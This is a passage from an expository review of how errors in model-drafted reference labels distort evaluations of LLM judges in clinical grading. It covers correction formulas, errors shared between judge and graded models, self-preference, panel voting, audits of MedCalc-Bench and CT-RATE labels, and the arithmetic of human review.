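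*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise argues that, for model judges in general, comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that holds for the first model may not hold for the second. But even a judge with the same error rates for every model distorts the scores. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), an example judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that is right half the time then scores 60%, and a perfect model scores 90%. The models are ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 30, and the raw score is too high for any model whose true accuracy is below 75%.

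The guarantee doesn't hold when there are three or more possible scores. Vossler and colleagues prove that some rankings then can't be recovered from the judge's scores alone, even with unlimited data and a judge that treats every candidate alike. Two different patterns of judge error can explain the same scores and imply opposite orders. So the result for pass/fail criteria shouldn't be extended to five-point scales like the one Geathers and colleagues used. In practice, when Vossler and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about the judges, rankings held up on benchmarks of difficult science questions and text summaries, but not on one of olympiad mathematics.

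### Rare conditions and rare failures

Sensitivity and specificity tell us more than accuracy when one answer is rare, but wrong labels can distort them much more. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives a formula for observed sensitivity when the two sets of errors are independent. Write p for prevalence, Se and Sp for the grader's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_R and Sp_R for those of the reference labels. Then

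observed sensitivity = [p·Se_R·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)(1 − Sp)] / [p·Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)].

The grader's sensitivity against the labels is the fraction of items labelled positive, rightly or wrongly, that the grader also marks positive.

If 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, labels with 100% sensitivity and 90% specificity mark all 100 as positive, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. A perfect grader correctly calls those 90 negative, but each counts as an error. It matches 100 of the 190 positive labels, so its observed sensitivity is 53%. Its observed accuracy is still 91%, but its observed balanced accuracy is 76%, which is further from the true value of 100%.

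In clinical grading the rare outcome is often a failed criterion, so the same problem affects specificity. If nine of the 19 "failed" labels on the unperturbed French dialogues were too strict and the other 170 labels were right, a perfect grader would match 95% of the labels, but its observed specificity would be 10/19, again 53%. An evaluator would probably conclude that the grader missed nearly half the failures.

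Real records contain errors of this kind. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* compared recorded diagnoses of diabetes in pregnancy with validated ones for 37,651 pregnancies, of which about 10% were affected. The records were correct for 96% of pregnancies and wrongly marked only 2.3% of unaffected ones as positive. Those false positives still made up 771 of the 4,159 recorded diagnoses, so a perfect model tested against these records would have an observed sensitivity of 81%.

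The team also added errors to the labels used to test a prediction model. False positive labels sharply lowered its ROC AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, while false negatives alone did less harm. But false positives raised average precision, another common measure, probably because its chance level equals the share of cases labelled positive, so adding positive labels lifts the score of even a useless model.

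Researchers have simulated the same distortion for labels that language models extract from radiology reports. They generated 10,000 synthetic cases at prevalences up to 90%, and varied the sensitivity and specificity of both the labels and the diagnostic model under test between 90% and 100%. For each combination they calculated the best and worst possible observed results and then ran 5,000 random trials. At low prevalence, observed sensitivity depended heavily on the labels' specificity. At high prevalence, observed specificity depended heavily on the labels' sensitivity. (The summary of the study gives 53% as the observed sensitivity of a perfect model at 10% prevalence and 95% label specificity. By the formula above, 95% gives 69%, and the 53% belongs to a specificity of 90%.)

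In the random trials, observed performance usually fell below true performance, and the researchers conclude that underestimation is likely in practice. But the direction of the bias follows from the trials' assumption that errors are independent. Sherwin's formula gives observed sensitivity as a weighted average of the grader's true sensitivity, which applies to the correct positive labels, and its false positive rate, which applies to the wrong ones. Any grader better than chance has a false positive rate below its sensitivity, so wrong positive labels can only lower observed sensitivity. The simulation is useful for estimating the size of the effect at each prevalence, but it can't show whether a real grader's score is too low or too high.

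Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that errors in the reference labels usually make a classifier look worse than it is if they are independent of the classifier's own errors, and better if the two are strongly correlated. He mainly criticizes the Matthews correlation coefficient, which some researchers recommend because a high value is supposed to require good results on both classes. Against an imperfect reference, a classifier no better than chance can still get a fairly high value, so switching to this metric doesn't solve the problem.

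### Unknown error rates

All of these formulas need r or its equivalents as an input, but most studies with silver labels have not measured it, and the value chosen greatly affects the result. Sherwin works through an example with 110 patients in which the new test has an observed specificity of 80%. With the same patients and test results, the new test's true specificity is 86% if the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, but 100% if the reference has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%.

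Finding r by comparing the labels with another reference raises the same question about that reference. Obradović acknowledges this regress and suggests that outside evidence, such as autopsies or patients' responses to treatment, can end it. An autopsy can't check a silver label for "asks about smoking". The nearest equivalent is adjudication by clinicians, who also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that when human labels are wrong, a judge's measured sensitivity reflects its agreement with the labelers rather than its correctness.

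The relation between the errors is harder still to establish, because counting shared errors requires knowing the right answers. Some statistical models try to estimate it from the pattern of agreement among several tests. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a complete gold standard, including many on such models. Studies have found that models with different assumptions about how errors are related can fit the same data well and still give different sensitivities and specificities, so a good fit is weak evidence that a model's assumption is right. Assuming independence for convenience is also risky, because the standard correction formulas all performed poorly in the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* when the errors were correlated.

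A study can still report how much its conclusions depend on the unknowns. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* evaluated software for finding strokes on head scans. The team kept only the radiologists' consensus, not their separate readings, so they couldn't measure how often the radiologists disagreed. Instead, they recalculated the software's sensitivity and specificity for 50,000 plausible pairs of reference error rates and discarded the pairs that implied a negative number of patients. These correspond to the "impossible" entries in the table above. The method covers uncertainty about r, but it still assumes that the reference's errors are unrelated to the software's.

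The bounds on g avoid that assumption but give a wider range. GPT-4o matched 85% of the labels on the perturbed French dialogues. If 95% of those labels are right, its true accuracy is between 80% and 90%. If only 85% are right, its true accuracy is between 70% and almost 100%.

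## Errors shared by the labelling model and the model being graded

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly on tasks with known answers, which are needed to count the errors. Their results show that independent errors are a poor default assumption, even for models from different companies.

### A worse grader with a higher score

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pass/fail items, 900 labels are correct. Grader X has a true accuracy of 92%, and its errors are independent of the labels' errors, so its observed accuracy against these labels is 83.6%.

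Grader Y has a true accuracy of 88%. It makes 120 errors, 50 of them on the 100 mislabelled items. It matches 830 correct labels and 50 wrong ones, so it scores 88.0% against the labels. Y's true accuracy is four points lower than X's, but its score is 4.4 points higher. A larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Y would repeat 12 of the labels' 100 mistakes by chance, and it overtakes X once it repeats more than 28. Researchers usually report this overlap as the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same items. Here, repeating 28 mistakes corresponds to a correlation of 0.16, and repeating 50 corresponds to 0.39.

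### Why two models make the same mistakes

Shared errors should be most common when the same model produces the labels and is graded against them, as GPT-4o was in the French study. Different models from one company often share much of their design and training data, so they may also misread some of the same passages.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, creates a similar link. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. Both large models then compared the two copies. On average, each judge's win rate for the copy trained on its own answers was 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' win rates for that copy. The excess was still 19% to 22% when the training answers came from an intermediate model that had learned from the judge.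 It fell to 8.9% with judges from the same series as the models that wrote the answers, and to 2.8% with judges from older series. The excess was about zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two judges.

Style seems to explain part of this preference. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits roughly halved the excess for the GPT and Gemini pair, from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise text from the copies they had influenced, so asking a model whether it recognises its own style is a weak safeguard. For clinical grading, this is mainly a concern when a model wrote the text being tested, because a transcript of a real student contains the student's style, whichever model labels it.

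An evaluator may also not know that two models are linked. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Models can also apply the same questionable standard without any special link between them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority vote of 100 people. This task is fairly close to judging whether a transcript supports a criterion. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items. About half of their answers on those items were "contradiction", although only 16.5%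 of all items were contradictions by the human vote. The models apparently call things contradictions more readily than most people do. Similarly, a grader and a labelling model might both require a student to say the word "tobacco", and would then agree with each other however lenient the medical school is.

### How often models err together

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even after the team accounted for models having the same developer.

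These percentages don't transfer directly to pass/fail criteria, which have only one possible wrong answer. In a more relevant experiment, the team used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, which is the simplest form of the silver-label design. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. An evaluator who drafts labels with last year's best model may therefore underrate a newer model that is better.

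In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a reversal much like that of graders X and Y. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). The change of format may explain some of this, but across the study, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. The study can't establish that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

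For newer models, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges fail on the same item. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs, with accuracies of 91% to 93%. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two models have the same error rate e and their errors have a correlation of φ, each repeats a share of the other's mistakes equal to

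s = e + φ(1 − e).

With e = 0.08 and φ = 0.56, s is about 0.60. If one such model drafted pass/fail labels and another acted as a grader whose answers were scored against them, the grader would score 93.5%, slightly above its true accuracy of 92%. An equally accurate grader with independent errors would score 85%. The first grader's score would be inflated by only 1.5 points, but it would have an undeserved lead of about eight points over the second.

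Using a different company's model did not reduce shared errors much. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight models, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

However, mistakes in the answer key can look like shared errors. Suppose that two judges are each truly 96% accurate, with independent errors, and that 4% of the key is wrong. Both judges will usually answer those items correctly, and the evaluator will mark them both wrong. Each judge would then appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46. If one of the judges were instead right 68% of the time, the apparent correlation would be about 0.10, not far from the 0.07 above.

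A few wrong labels could thus account for much of the 0.56. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the reference labels for ten weaker judges and found that the average correlation hardly changed. That is weaker evidence about strong judges, which make so few errors of their own that bad labels can account for most of their apparent errors. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for the correlation on their second dataset, which covers safety. The same three leading models were 71% accurate there, with a correlation of 0.60. If the models' errors were independent, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce those figures.

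### Panels of models as labellers

The original silver standard relied on votes among separately built systems, and a panel of language models looks like a way to restore that protection. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. This is the same correction that applies to criteria sharing a dialogue. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. Ten human votes on the same kinds of items were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

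Kohli's panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Simulated judges with the same error rates but independent votes would have reached 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their votes had been independent. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed little of the gap to 94%, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

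The effective number of votes measures redundancy, not accuracy. In *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small models to six leading ones. But this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves.

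Voting also can't detect a failure that every voter misses. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of those models as valid or invalid. Most of the 14 models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid items, even after the team repaired badly formatted answers.

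This limits what any voting rule can catch. If one objection were enough to reject an item, the panel would still pass the 26% of invalid items that every model accepted. It could also reject up to 42% of the valid feedback, since all 14 models correctly accepted only 58% of it. A majority vote caught 19% of the invalid items. The best rule the team found, which rejected an item after four objections, caught 31%, but the team needed human labels to choose that threshold. If a clinical panel behaved similarly, it would unanimously pass about 5 of every 20 failed criteria, and those wrong labels would appear to be the most reliable in the dataset.

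The task was programming feedback, so the exact percentages may not carry over to medicine. *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, found a similar weakness. Even the strictest model judge passed nearly half of the answers that human reviewers agreed were failures. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%, but neither this improvement nor the repeatability of GPT-4o's labels is evidence of accuracy.

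### Favouritism in medical studies

Medical studies have mostly measured whether models favour their own answers, which is related to sharing errors but not the same. A model acting as judge could overrate its own prose and still make mistakes about a student's consultation that are independent of the graded model's mistakes.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher, on average, than the other seven judges placed the same answers. All eight did this, with or without a scoring rubric. In 200 simulated consultations, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. Because every judge ranked the same answers, a model can't get a high bias score simply by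 writing well. But the score compares each model's rankings with those of other models, so it doesn't show which rankings physicians would prefer.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did. Five of six comparisons within a family also showed favouritism, so replacing the labelling model with another from the same family is probably not enough to remove this bias.

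Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, report the opposite. GPT-5.4-mini scored five models' answers to medical questions, including GPT-5.4's, on scales from 1 to 5 where higher is worse. To check for favouritism, the team compared GPT-5.4-mini's scores with human scores on 230 answers, 27 of them from GPT-5.4. In the table below, a negative number in the middle columns means GPT-5.4-mini was more lenient than the humans. A negative difference would suggest favouritism towards GPT-5.4. The intervals are calculated from the published agreement rates and treat the answers as independent.

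| Measure | GPT-5.4 answers | Other answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplification | −0.04 | −0.17 | +0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) |
| Incompleteness | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.03 (−0.14 to 0.20) |
| Lack of practical guidance | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.09) |

On oversimplification, the study's main measure, the judge scored GPT-5.4 more harshly, if anything, which is evidence against strong favouritism. For the other two measures, a sample this small would reliably detect only a bias of about a quarter of a point. The four best models were at most 0.16 points apart on any measure, so a bias large enough to reorder them could easily have gone undetected. Llama 3.3, in last place, was more than half a point behind, so its rank seems secure. Detecting a bias of 0.1 would take roughly 250 human-scored answers from each group. Xu and colleagues call the comparison a diagnostic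 check and recommend larger samples and judges from other families.

### From known answers to clinical judgment

Researchers can count errors on exam questions and preference datasets because the answers are already set. These counts can show that models often fail on the same items and that using models from different companies doesn't prevent this, but they can't give the value of s for a criterion such as "responds with empathy", where the right answer depends on what clinicians would accept.

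In their one task that required judgment, Kim and colleagues had twenty models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65 on average. This may be too high, since an odd human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction. Li and colleagues found less bias on mathematics than on writing and other questions with several acceptable answers. Both results suggest that shared errors are at least as common on vague criteria as on factual ones, though neither study gives a figure for clinical text.

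Measuring that figure requires clinicians to judge a sample of items on which the grader and the label agree. Many studies send experts only the disagreements, which saves time but misses any errors the two share.

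## Audits of clinical benchmarks labelled by models

Several teams have reworked the answers to clinical benchmarks already in use. These audits give the most direct evidence of how often model-made labels are wrong, although in most of them another model did much of the checking. The most thorough audit covers MedCalc-Bench, whose labels are risk scores and other values that doctors calculate from a patient's record. Systems tested on it produce a number instead of a pass or fail, but their measured accuracy depends on the reference labels in the same way.

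### How MedCalc-Bench got its labels

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers 55 popular medical calculators, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores how responsive a patient is. GPT-3.5 searched 180,000 public patient notes for ones that suited each calculator. GPT-4 extracted the values the calculator needed, such as age or blood sodium, and a script computed the answer. The search found usable notes for only 34 calculators. For each of the other 21, the team generated 20 notes from templates or had clinicians write them. These notes account for 420 of the 1,047 test items, so GPT-4 extracted values from real notes for about 627.

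Medical professionals then verified and corrected the extracted values. According to an appendix, these reviewers were also authors on the paper. The test labels are therefore reviewed silver labels, drafted by models as in the French study but checked by people with medical training.

### Three rounds of checking

Ye and colleagues audited the original release in three phases. In the first, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to assess whether each label was sound. Its input was the patient note, the question, the label, and the values and rule behind the label. They ran it five times on each item and counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs rated it unsound. This flagged 279 of the 1,047 labels (26.6%), spread over 40 calculators. GPT-4 had extracted values from real notes for only 34 calculators, so its extraction errors can't explain all the flags. A physician on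 the team picked seven flagged items in his own specialty and agreed with Gemini's assessment each time, but he read it before judging, so it may have anchored him.

In the second phase, the same model was given only the note and the question. It computed the answer itself, with web search and a code tool, or gave no answer if the note didn't support one. If at least four of five runs agreed, or three agreed and another came close, their answer became the new label. This produced new labels for 887 items. The old and new labels differed by more than 5% on 220 of them, and Gemini marked another 66 as impossible to calculate from the note. These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test set.

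The old labels went wrong in three main ways, the first being that GPT-4 sometimes extracted the wrong value. For example, one question asked for a patient's anion gap, a measure of acid build-up in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The note gave no albumin level, and GPT-4 apparently used the haemoglobin level, 17.1 g/dL, which is impossibly high for albumin. The uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which fits a patient with severe acidosis. The correction adds 2.5 × (4 − 17.1), so the label came out as −2.75. The medical professionals who reviewed the extractions did not correct the albumin value.

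Other errors came from the scripts. The Glasgow Coma Scale script counted a value twice, which made patients appear more responsive than they were. In a third group of errors, the question didn't fit the patient. One question required correcting a woman's sodium level for high blood sugar when her blood sugar was dangerously low. The script applied the formula anyway and returned 139.392.

In the third phase, three physicians among the authors recalculated 50 cases, one physician per case, without seeing the old or new labels. The old labels matched the physicians' answers on 10 cases (20%) and the new labels on 37 (74%).

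### What the 50 cases can show

The team chose the 50 cases from the 286 disputed items, favouring those where the old and new labels differed most. The accuracies of 20% for the old labels and 74% for the new ones therefore apply to these cases, not to the labels in general. Even with so few cases, the confidence intervals (11% to 33% and 60% to 84%) are far apart, so the new labels are almost certainly better where the two sets differ widely.

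The claim that "at least" 27.3% of the labels are wrong or incomputable is less secure. That figure counts every disputed item as an error in the old label, but the physicians agreed with the old label on a fifth of the cases they saw. If that share held for all 286 disputed items, about 229 old labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The second and third phases also used different tolerances. In the second phase, an item with an old label of 3 and a new label of 4 was flagged because the two differ by 25%. In the third, a whole-number score counted as agreeing with the physician's if it was within one point, so some flagged labels would have passed.

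There are also reasons to think the rate is higher. The 160 items without a new label are probably harder than average. The old and new labels agree on the remaining 601, but GPT-4 and Gemini may have made the same mistakes, and the physicians checked none of these items. Ye and colleagues also mention another team that recommended removing 10.3% of the test items after a clinician review. An error rate between 20% and 30% seems plausible, but the audit can't determine the exact figure.

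In the paper's appendix, Ye and colleagues extend the physicians' results to the whole test set and estimate that the old labels are off by 19.8% on average and the new ones by at most 9.3%. They call this conservative because they assume that every undisputed old label is perfect. But they also assume that the 50 cases are typical of the disputed items, although they deliberately looked for large disagreements, and they count the 160 items without a new label as cases where old and new agree. The true difference is probably smaller.

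A single physician per case can't show how often physicians would disagree, but their comments suggest that they often would. Many notes cover several weeks of a patient's care, and the question doesn't specify which day to score. Some rules have also changed. Doctors compare opioid doses by converting them to an equivalent dose of morphine, and 100 mg of methadone a day converts to 1,200 mg of morphine under older US guidance but 470 mg under the current guidance. Adjudicators would have to choose a guideline before they could settle on a label.

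### Scores against old and new labels

Ye and colleagues tested four leading models from February 2026 on the 887 items with new labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones.

A model can miss both labels when the answer is a number, so the earlier formula for A − g needs a small change. The rise in a model's score equals the share of items in dispute times the difference between its rates of matching the new and old labels on those items. The disputed share is 286/887, or 32%, so a rise of 16 to 23 points means that the models' match rate on the disputed items was roughly 50 to 70 percentage points higher with the new labels than with the old. The models evidently didn't repeat many of the old mistakes, which makes sense because a stronger model is unlikely to confuse haemoglobin with albumin, and a model that never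 runs the faulty script won't reproduce its bugs.

The rise is probably overstated, though. The new labels also come from a model, Gemini, and exist only where its runs agreed with one another. Other leading models may make some of the same errors as Gemini and have them scored as correct. The physicians disagreed with 13 of the 50 new labels they checked, so the labels do contain errors that other models could share.

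The old labels may also have put the models in the wrong order, because the rise varied by about seven points from model to model and the best and worst models were only 6.9 points apart on those labels.

The MedCalc-Bench team has released several corrected versions since November 2025, and scores depend heavily on which version is used. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2. The difference doesn't measure label error alone, because the revision replaced about 70% of the test items and annotations. Anthropic had reported 54.4% for the same model without naming the version. Ye and colleagues infer that Anthropic used the original, though their own score on that version was about eight points higher.

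Later versions have errors too. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reviewed the code for all 55 calculators and found more than 20 errors, several of which affected the reference labels. In one script, a misspelled field name, "liver_diease", gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it. An error like this recurs on every run, so rerunning the labelling pipeline would never expose it.

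Krohn-Grimberghe then examined 58 test items from MedCalc-Bench Verified, a corrected release, that two models in turn had got wrong even when given the calculator's rules. He attributed 19 to faulty labels or scoring and 29 to errors by the stronger model, GPT-5.2, and couldn't decide on 10. He worked alone with help from several models, including GPT-5.2, so the exact split is uncertain, but bad labels probably account for a good share of the stronger model's apparent failures.

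By October 2026, at least some researchers had stopped using the original labels. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites both audits as the reason for using a later Verified release, on which its system scored 86.73%. A model writes the code for each calculator and revises it for up to four rounds, comparing its output with the reference answers to eight training examples. If the benchmark's script still has a bug, these revisions could reproduce it in the new code, which would raise the score.

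### Training on wrong labels

Developers often use benchmark labels to train models as well as to test them. To measure how the labels affect training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The only difference was that one copy was rewarded mainly for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones.

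The January 2026 version of the paper compared the two copies on the 887 test items, using the new labels as the right answers. The copy trained on new labels scored 71.4% and the other scored 62.6%. But Gemini had produced the new labels for training and testing in the same way. A model that learned to reproduce Gemini's labelling, including its mistakes, would do well on this test even if the new labels were no better than the old ones.

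The April 2026 version therefore leads with results on the 50 cases that physicians had recalculated. Both copies of the model began at 28%. Late in training, the copy trained on new labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%, a gap of 13.5 points. Because a model no longer gets credit on this test for repeating Gemini's mistakes, the gap is much better evidence that the model learned something medically correct from the new labels.

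The table also includes three further tests. For those, it gives results at the less random of two sampling settings.

| Test set | Source of the answers | Trained on old labels (%) | Trained on new labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed cases | One physician per case | 38.4 | 51.9 |
| 887 test items | Mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.6 | 71.4 |
| MedQA, a set of medical exam questions | Exam answer key | 78.2 | 79.2 |
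| MedCalc-Bench 1.2 | Benchmark's revised labels | 63.0 | 64.1 |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | Benchmark's revised labels | 62.3 | 64.2 |

The 13.5-point gap doesn't show how much training on bad labels lowers accuracy in general, because the 50 test cases are ones where the old and new labels differ. The physicians had mostly sided with the new labels, so the copy trained on those was likely to score higher. The gap amounts to about seven cases. Its published interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is too narrow to include the uncertainty from testing on so few cases, since a single accuracy of 52% on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 14 points.

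Part of the gap may also come from learning when not to answer. The old labels always give an answer, so the copy trained on them was never rewarded for correctly declining. About 6% of the new training labels indicate that no answer is possible, and such items counted as the largest disagreements when the 50 cases were selected.

The last three rows show smaller gains but are perhaps more convincing, because neither Gemini nor the audit team produced the answers in those sets. The copy trained on new labels scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher on all three sets at both sampling settings. The benefit seems real, but small outside the task the model trained on.

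Models can also be trained on labels that contain some errors. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* found that correcting the training labels had a negligible effect on a model that predicts diabetes in pregnancy, while correcting the test labels changed its measured performance. However, few of those labels were wrong, and the model was a simple statistical one, which may be less able than a language model to learn the specific mistakes in its labels.

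### Chest scans relabelled by GPT-5.4

CT-RATE is a large public collection of chest CT scans, each with a radiologist's report and report-derived labels for 18 abnormalities. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 of the reports. The old and new labels agreed on 96.4% of about 440,000 judgments, with a kappa of 0.88.

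Overall agreement was 96.4%, but for lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes, it was 79.4%, with a kappa of only 0.31. This category accounts for roughly a third of all the disagreements. Many of them seem to concern the definition of the label. Some reports mention lymph nodes a few millimetres across, which are not enlarged, and the old labels counted some of these as positive. An auditor who looked only at overall agreement would have missed this problem, which matters because doctors use lymph nodes to determine how far a lung cancer has spread.

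A radiology fellow compared samples of the disputed labels with the reports, and a senior radiologist made the final decisions. Excluding the few cases where both labels were acceptable, they sided with GPT-5.4 on 91 of 99 disputed labels for lymphadenopathy and on 72 of 97 for the other 17 abnormalities.

These wins come from only the 3.6% of judgments on which the two sets of labels disagree. If the radiologists' decisions are typical of all the disputes, replacing the old labels with GPT-5.4's would raise accuracy by about two percentage points. The team also had radiologists label 100 randomly chosen reports, including judgments on which the old labels and GPT-5.4 agreed. On a measure that combines missed and false findings, the old labels scored 93.8 out of 100 and GPT-5.4's scored 95.1. A majority vote of three models, two of them from OpenAI, scored 96.0.

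The old CT-RATE labels were already fairly good for most purposes, and the audit mainly helped by finding the category where they weren't. The auditing radiologists judged whether each label matched the written report. If the original radiologist overlooked something on the scan, all the labels for it will be wrong, and no audit of the text can find the error.

### Error rates in other benchmarks

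Other audits from 2026 report error rates from 1% to well over half. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tested whether a system could answer questions about hospital records that contain statements such as "no chest pain" or "sister had a heart attack". Software generated the reference answers, and physicians corrected 54 of them. Stinard, an emergency physician, later checked 120 questions and found that 56% of their reference answers were still defective. Some attributed a relative's disease to the patient, a mistake the benchmark was supposed to detect.

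Stinard had also built the system and written the original answers, so he based his main result on the ratings of two outside physicians. On 50 questions where they agreed, his system was 22 points more accurate than a model without the records. When answers were scored by keyword matching against the reference answers, the improvement was 39.5 points. The two figures cover different questions, so faulty references may explain only part of the difference.

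Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of label. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a model judged whether texts attributed sensitive diagnoses to patients. An annotator reviewed 186 positive reference labels for which the model had cited only symptoms as evidence, and changed 118 of them to negative. In a random sample of 300 texts written by the models under test, 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, but it missed no diagnoses. In the French examinations, a labelling model that erred almost entirely towards "yes", as this judge did, would pass students who had missed a criterion, and there would be few wrongly failed students to alert a reviewer.

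*ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions in obstetric and gynaecological care, did much better. Three resident physicians who had not helped to build it reviewed the same 100 items, chosen at random from 1,500. They judged 96 of the answers correct, one incorrect and three uncertain. All three reached the same verdict on 90 items. The reviewers could see the existing answers, which tends to favour those labels, but the random sample and outside reviewers make this design stronger than those of most of the other audits.

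Answer keys for exam questions contain errors too. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the published answers to 612 medical questions. On most of them, the leading models had disagreed or all twelve models in the study had been marked wrong. Claude chose its own answer to each question before assessing the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined 136 objections and upheld 125. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and left the ranking almost unchanged, so a benchmark with many disputed answers can still rank models consistently.

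The study also shows how hard it is for models to audit labels on their own. On 94 of the questions that no model got right, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same "wrong" answer. The audit upheld objections to the answer keys for 59 of these, and on 45 the reviewer's answer was the one the models preferred. On those 45, either the key is wrong or the reviewer, which is also a model, made the same mistake as the others. The disputed questions have been released so that clinicians can decide.

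## Experiments on people who review model-generated labels

People had already reviewed many of the labels that the audits found to be wrong. In MedCalc-Bench, reviewers with medical training left a haemoglobin value where an albumin value belonged. Reviewers can also add errors by changing labels that the model got right.

### When review improves the labels

Let a be the share of draft labels that are right, c the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of right drafts that the reviewer spoils. Undercorrection is then 1 − c, and overcorrection is o. After review, the share of labels that are right is

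r′ = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c.

If 900 of 1,000 draft labels are right, a reviewer who catches 31% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the right labels fixes 31 errors and adds 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.6%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the right labels fixes 80 and adds 9, which raises accuracy to 97.1%.

Review helps only if c/o is greater than a/(1 − a). The last column of the table gives the catch rate needed to offset wrongly changing 1% of the correct labels.

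| Drafts that are right (%) | After weak review (%) | After careful review (%) | Catch rate needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 82.2 | 95.2 | 4 |
| 90 | 88.6 | 97.1 | 9 |
| 95 | 91.8 | 98.1 | 19 |
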